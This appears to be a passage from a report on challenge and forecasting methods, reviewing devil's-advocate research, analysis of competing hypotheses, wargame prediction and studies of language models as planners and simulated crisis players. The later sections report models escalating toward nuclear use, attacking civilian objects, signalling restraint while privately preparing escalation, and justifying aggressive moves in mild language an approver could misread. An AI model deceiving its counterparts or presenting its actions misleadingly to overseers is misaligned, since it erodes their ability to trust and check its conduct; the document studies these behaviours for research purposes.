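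People may take an objection less seriously when they know that someone was told to make it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups that included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority came up with more and better solutions than groups that included any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

The two results are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. De Dreu and Weingart also cite an experiment in which teams decided better when their members disagreed before the discussion began. But their meta-analysis of team conflict found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, perhaps because struggling teams argue more. For the hospital, the evidence favours inviting a receptionist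 who thinks the merger is a mistake over telling a supporter to object. A language model told to criticise is closer to an assigned critic than to a sincere one, although these experiments involved only people.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses, a written procedure developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA, to challenge their own conclusions. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Tanks moving towards a border, for example, fit both an exercise and an invasion, so they do little to help the analyst choose between the two. Stocks of fresh blood at the front would be evidence against an exercise.

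Experiments give this method little support. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) had 24 people investigate a complicated case with many items of evidence. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested 50 intelligence analysts on a task with known correct probabilities. Half had recently trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and used it, while the rest worked as they liked. The trained group better judged which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

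Simple arithmetic helped much more. An analyst might assign probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to three explanations, although only one can be true and the total should be 100%. Correcting such totals and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. An approver who has several assessors' forecasts can do the same in a few minutes.

### Do wargames predict?

Many wargame designers say that a game explores what could happen and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), a standard text, treats games as a way to study decisions, not to calculate outcomes. One reason games don't estimate likelihood is that each follows a single path. If a plan has a one-in-five chance of failing, a single game will show success 80% of the time, and five independent games will all show success about 33% of the time. Umpires also steer games towards whatever they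 want to study, so the share of games in which a plan fails doesn't measure its chance of failing.

On this view, a wargame is most useful for discovering a reaction that nobody had considered. A forecaster can then estimate how likely that reaction is.

Some evidence suggests that role-playing can predict decisions, though. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) used disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute. Game theorists and one set of participants read the descriptions and predicted what the parties would decide, while other participants acted out the conflicts.

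| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 158 | 64% |

Acting out a conflict may help because each player responds to what the others do, and it is hard for one person to imagine how several people would respond to each other. But more than a third of the role-plays ended in the wrong decision, so a manager who ran only one could easily be misled. Participants also chose from a short list of decisions, and the study covered people's decisions rather than the outcomes of battles. It shows that repeated role-plays can provide useful forecasts of people's choices, contrary to the strict view.

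### Language models as planners and players in 2024

Language models make it easy to produce many plans and play many games. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write courses of action for a simulated attack across a river. They tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each plan earned 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every retreat or loss.

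The system wrote a plan within seconds. After two rounds of human feedback, its best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert. But its plans led to more friendly losses than the other methods, probably because each unit received one order at the start, while the expert could give new orders throughout. People also did part of the planning, since their feedback included specific instructions, such as to split the force and attack both enemy artillery units.

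The enemy in this test held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so the plans never faced the adaptive opponent that doctrine requires. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises the habit of judging such systems mainly by tactical success, because a plan can score well on enemy losses while breaking legal and ethical limits.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. The models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of the 21 possible actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

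Some of the differences were worrying. When the researchers added the president's orders to protect American lives and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often. Among the human teams that de-escalated in the first move, about 65% took aggressive actions in the second, compared with 73–86% for the models, although the uncertainties were large.

The simulated players hardly disagreed with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change its choices. Such a model would make a poor red team, since it would produce much the same discussion whoever it was supposed to represent.

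Other early results showed escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. It also cites a comparison across 400 scenarios in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of model can therefore change what a simulated enemy does. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), all three tested models attacked civilian objects in simulated crises.

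### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still escalate, but how much they escalate depends heavily on the scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. The models often signalled restraint while preparing to escalate. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

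Deadlines changed the models' behaviour considerably. Excluding games between copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Someone who tested a plan against GPT-5.2 without a deadline might conclude that the enemy would stay passive. The number of games was very small, and no people played them for comparison, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have been more willing to back down.

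The wording of a prompt also affects how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and an emphasis on norms greatly reduced escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine would consider it as a move in an academic game. Their behaviour in a wargame may therefore differ from the advice they would give a real commander.

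*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study comparing models with people. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, played four crises that groups of MBA students had already played. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, they did so in 16–33% of cases, which is about what random choice would produce, since each decision had three to six options.

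The students also chose more severe actions in the second round, but their increase was moderate. Claude and Gemini increased the severity most. All the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, so an approver who read only those explanations could underestimate how aggressive the actions were.

The students' decisions are a weak standard, because each came from a single group and another group might have chosen differently. The study also doesn't show that the students chose better than the model. But it gives a reason not to treat a model's second-round moves as a forecast of what people would do.

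A separate problem is that models may play too uniformly. The six models differed a good deal from one another. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and adding the students lowered it only to 0.39. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports from earlier research that individual models become more deterministic as they grow more capable. If one model makes nearly the same moves every time, a thousand games provide little more information than one. A planner who wants a range of enemy reactions should use several models and vary the scenario, then have people who know the opponent judge which reactions are plausible.

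Nobody has yet explained why the models escalate. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which two nuclear-armed AI players had a border dispute, and they argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers need to find the cause. This matters for testing plans. If the models escalate because the game rewards winning, its designers can change the rules, but if the tendency comes from training, it may appear in every game.

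The US armed forces are going ahead with AI in wargames. A senior Air Force official said in November 2026 that AI would transform them (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The Naval War College has held its first conference on AI wargaming (Wargaming Weekly, 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*). *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned tournament in which Marines and other service members would face an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Wins and losses would show how well the AI fights, but to find out whether it behaves like a human enemy, the organisers would also need people to play the enemy in the same scenarios.
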